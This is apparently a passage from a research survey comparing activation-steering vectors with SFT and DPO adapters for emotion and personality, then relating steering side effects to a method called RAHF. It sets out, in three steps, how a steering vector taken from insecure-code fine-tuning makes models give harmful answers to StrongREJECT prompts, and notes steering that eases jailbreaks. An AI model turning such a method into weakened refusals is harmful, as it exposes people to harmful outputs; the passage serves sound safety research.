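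Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, compared run-time vectors directly with SFT and DPO adapters. They tried to make four chat models express emotions such as joy or anger, and tested the result in several ways. In the table, "open-ended success" is the percentage of free responses in which GPT-4o recognised the intended emotion. "Self-report" is the percentage of multiple-choice questions in which the model chose that emotion as its own. GPT-4o also rated fluency and coherence from 1 to 5. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B:

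| Method | Open-ended success (%) | Self-report (%) | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 87.3 | 100.0 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vectors at all layers, strength 0.55 | 72.7 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Vectors at all layers, strength 0.80 | 92.4 | 33.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Vectors at two middle layers, strength 5 | 74.5 | 98.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| SFT adapter | 73.5 | 46.7 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO adapter | 57.8 | 34.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

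Applying the vectors at all layers produced the intended emotion most often, but only at a strength that made the text incoherent. Applying them at two middle layers matched the SFT adapter on free responses and did far better on self-report, with somewhat lower text quality. Finding the best layers and strength required a large search. Prompting needed no such search and did well on every measure, although words such as "slightly" or "intensely" gave only limited control over how much emotion the model showed.

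DPO did worst among the methods that kept the text readable, and further training changed its results unpredictably. This does not show that vectors are generally better than DPO, because the DPO and SFT adapters in the table used different datasets, and an emotion is closer to a single concept than a general preference is.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also steered personality traits, and the ranking of methods depended on the test. SFT and DPO adapters did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire about extraversion but poorly when the model had to respond to situations or write in an extraverted style. On those two tests, steering vectors applied at a few layers matched or beat the best prompt. This is a reason to trust written responses more than multiple-choice benchmarks when evaluating RAHF.

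### Unintended changes in behaviour

Steering towards one quality can change others. In tests by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, vectors for joy made Llama-3.1-8B worse at correcting false claims in questions, more biased, and more likely to answer harmful requests. Vectors for anger raised toxicity but made the model a little better at protecting private information. Side effects also appeared without run-time vectors. Prompting for joy weakened safety, and an SFT adapter that increased neuroticism made jailbreaks easier.

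Some of these effects could matter for RAHF. Vectors for agreeableness made the model endorse stereotypes more often, and RAHF's preferred instruction is to give responses that are "positive" and "agreeable". The side effect may not carry over, because an agreeable personality is not quite the same as an agreeable answer and RAHF also learns from preference pairs. If it does, Liu and colleagues' one safety test, in which the model has to recognise harmful sentences, would probably not detect it.

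Steering can also spread a fault from a narrow task to unrelated ones. Researchers had already found that fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code can make it behave badly on many other subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a run-time vector can do the same. (This is a different team from the one behind BiPO.) Their main experiment had three steps:

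1. Train a LoRA adapter on requests for code paired with insecure answers.
2. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 requests, without the answers, and average the difference between their hidden states at each target layer.
3. Add three times this average to the original model's hidden states at the target layers, both while it processes a new prompt and while it writes the first few tokens.

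They then gave the models harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, which have little to do with insecure code. The table gives the percentage of prompts that received a coherent, harmful answer:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.00 | 19.81 | 23.32 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.60 | 21.73 | 57.51 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.88 | 1.92 | 11.18 |
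| Llama3.1-8B | 2.24 | 0.64 | 20.45 |

Steering with the vector made every model more harmful than the fine-tuning that produced the vector. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the content of the training data evidently mattered. The exact rates are less certain. At a strength of 3, Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers to 23.32 percent of prompts in the main results but only 12.78 percent in a separate test of different strengths. In that test, the rate was 37.38 percent at a strength of 2.5. At a strength of 5, it was zero because the model could no longer write coherently.

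"Emergent misalignment" may also be too broad a name for what Cao and colleagues measured. The original work on insecure code found bad behaviour in answers to ordinary open-ended questions, whereas StrongREJECT and the team's other benchmark consist of harmful requests. The results therefore mainly show that the vectors weaken refusals. Cao and colleagues cite other work in which even vectors meant to reduce needless refusals or enforce an output format made jailbreaks easier.

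The experiment used run-time vectors, but they were built much like RAHF-Dual's, by enlarging the difference between two models' hidden states on the same text. RAHF's data is much broader than a set of insecure programs, but a fault more common in the preferred responses would still enter its difference vectors. Researchers could test this by adding a little insecure code to the preferred responses, training RAHF and DPO on the same pairs, and comparing the two models' answers on unrelated subjects.
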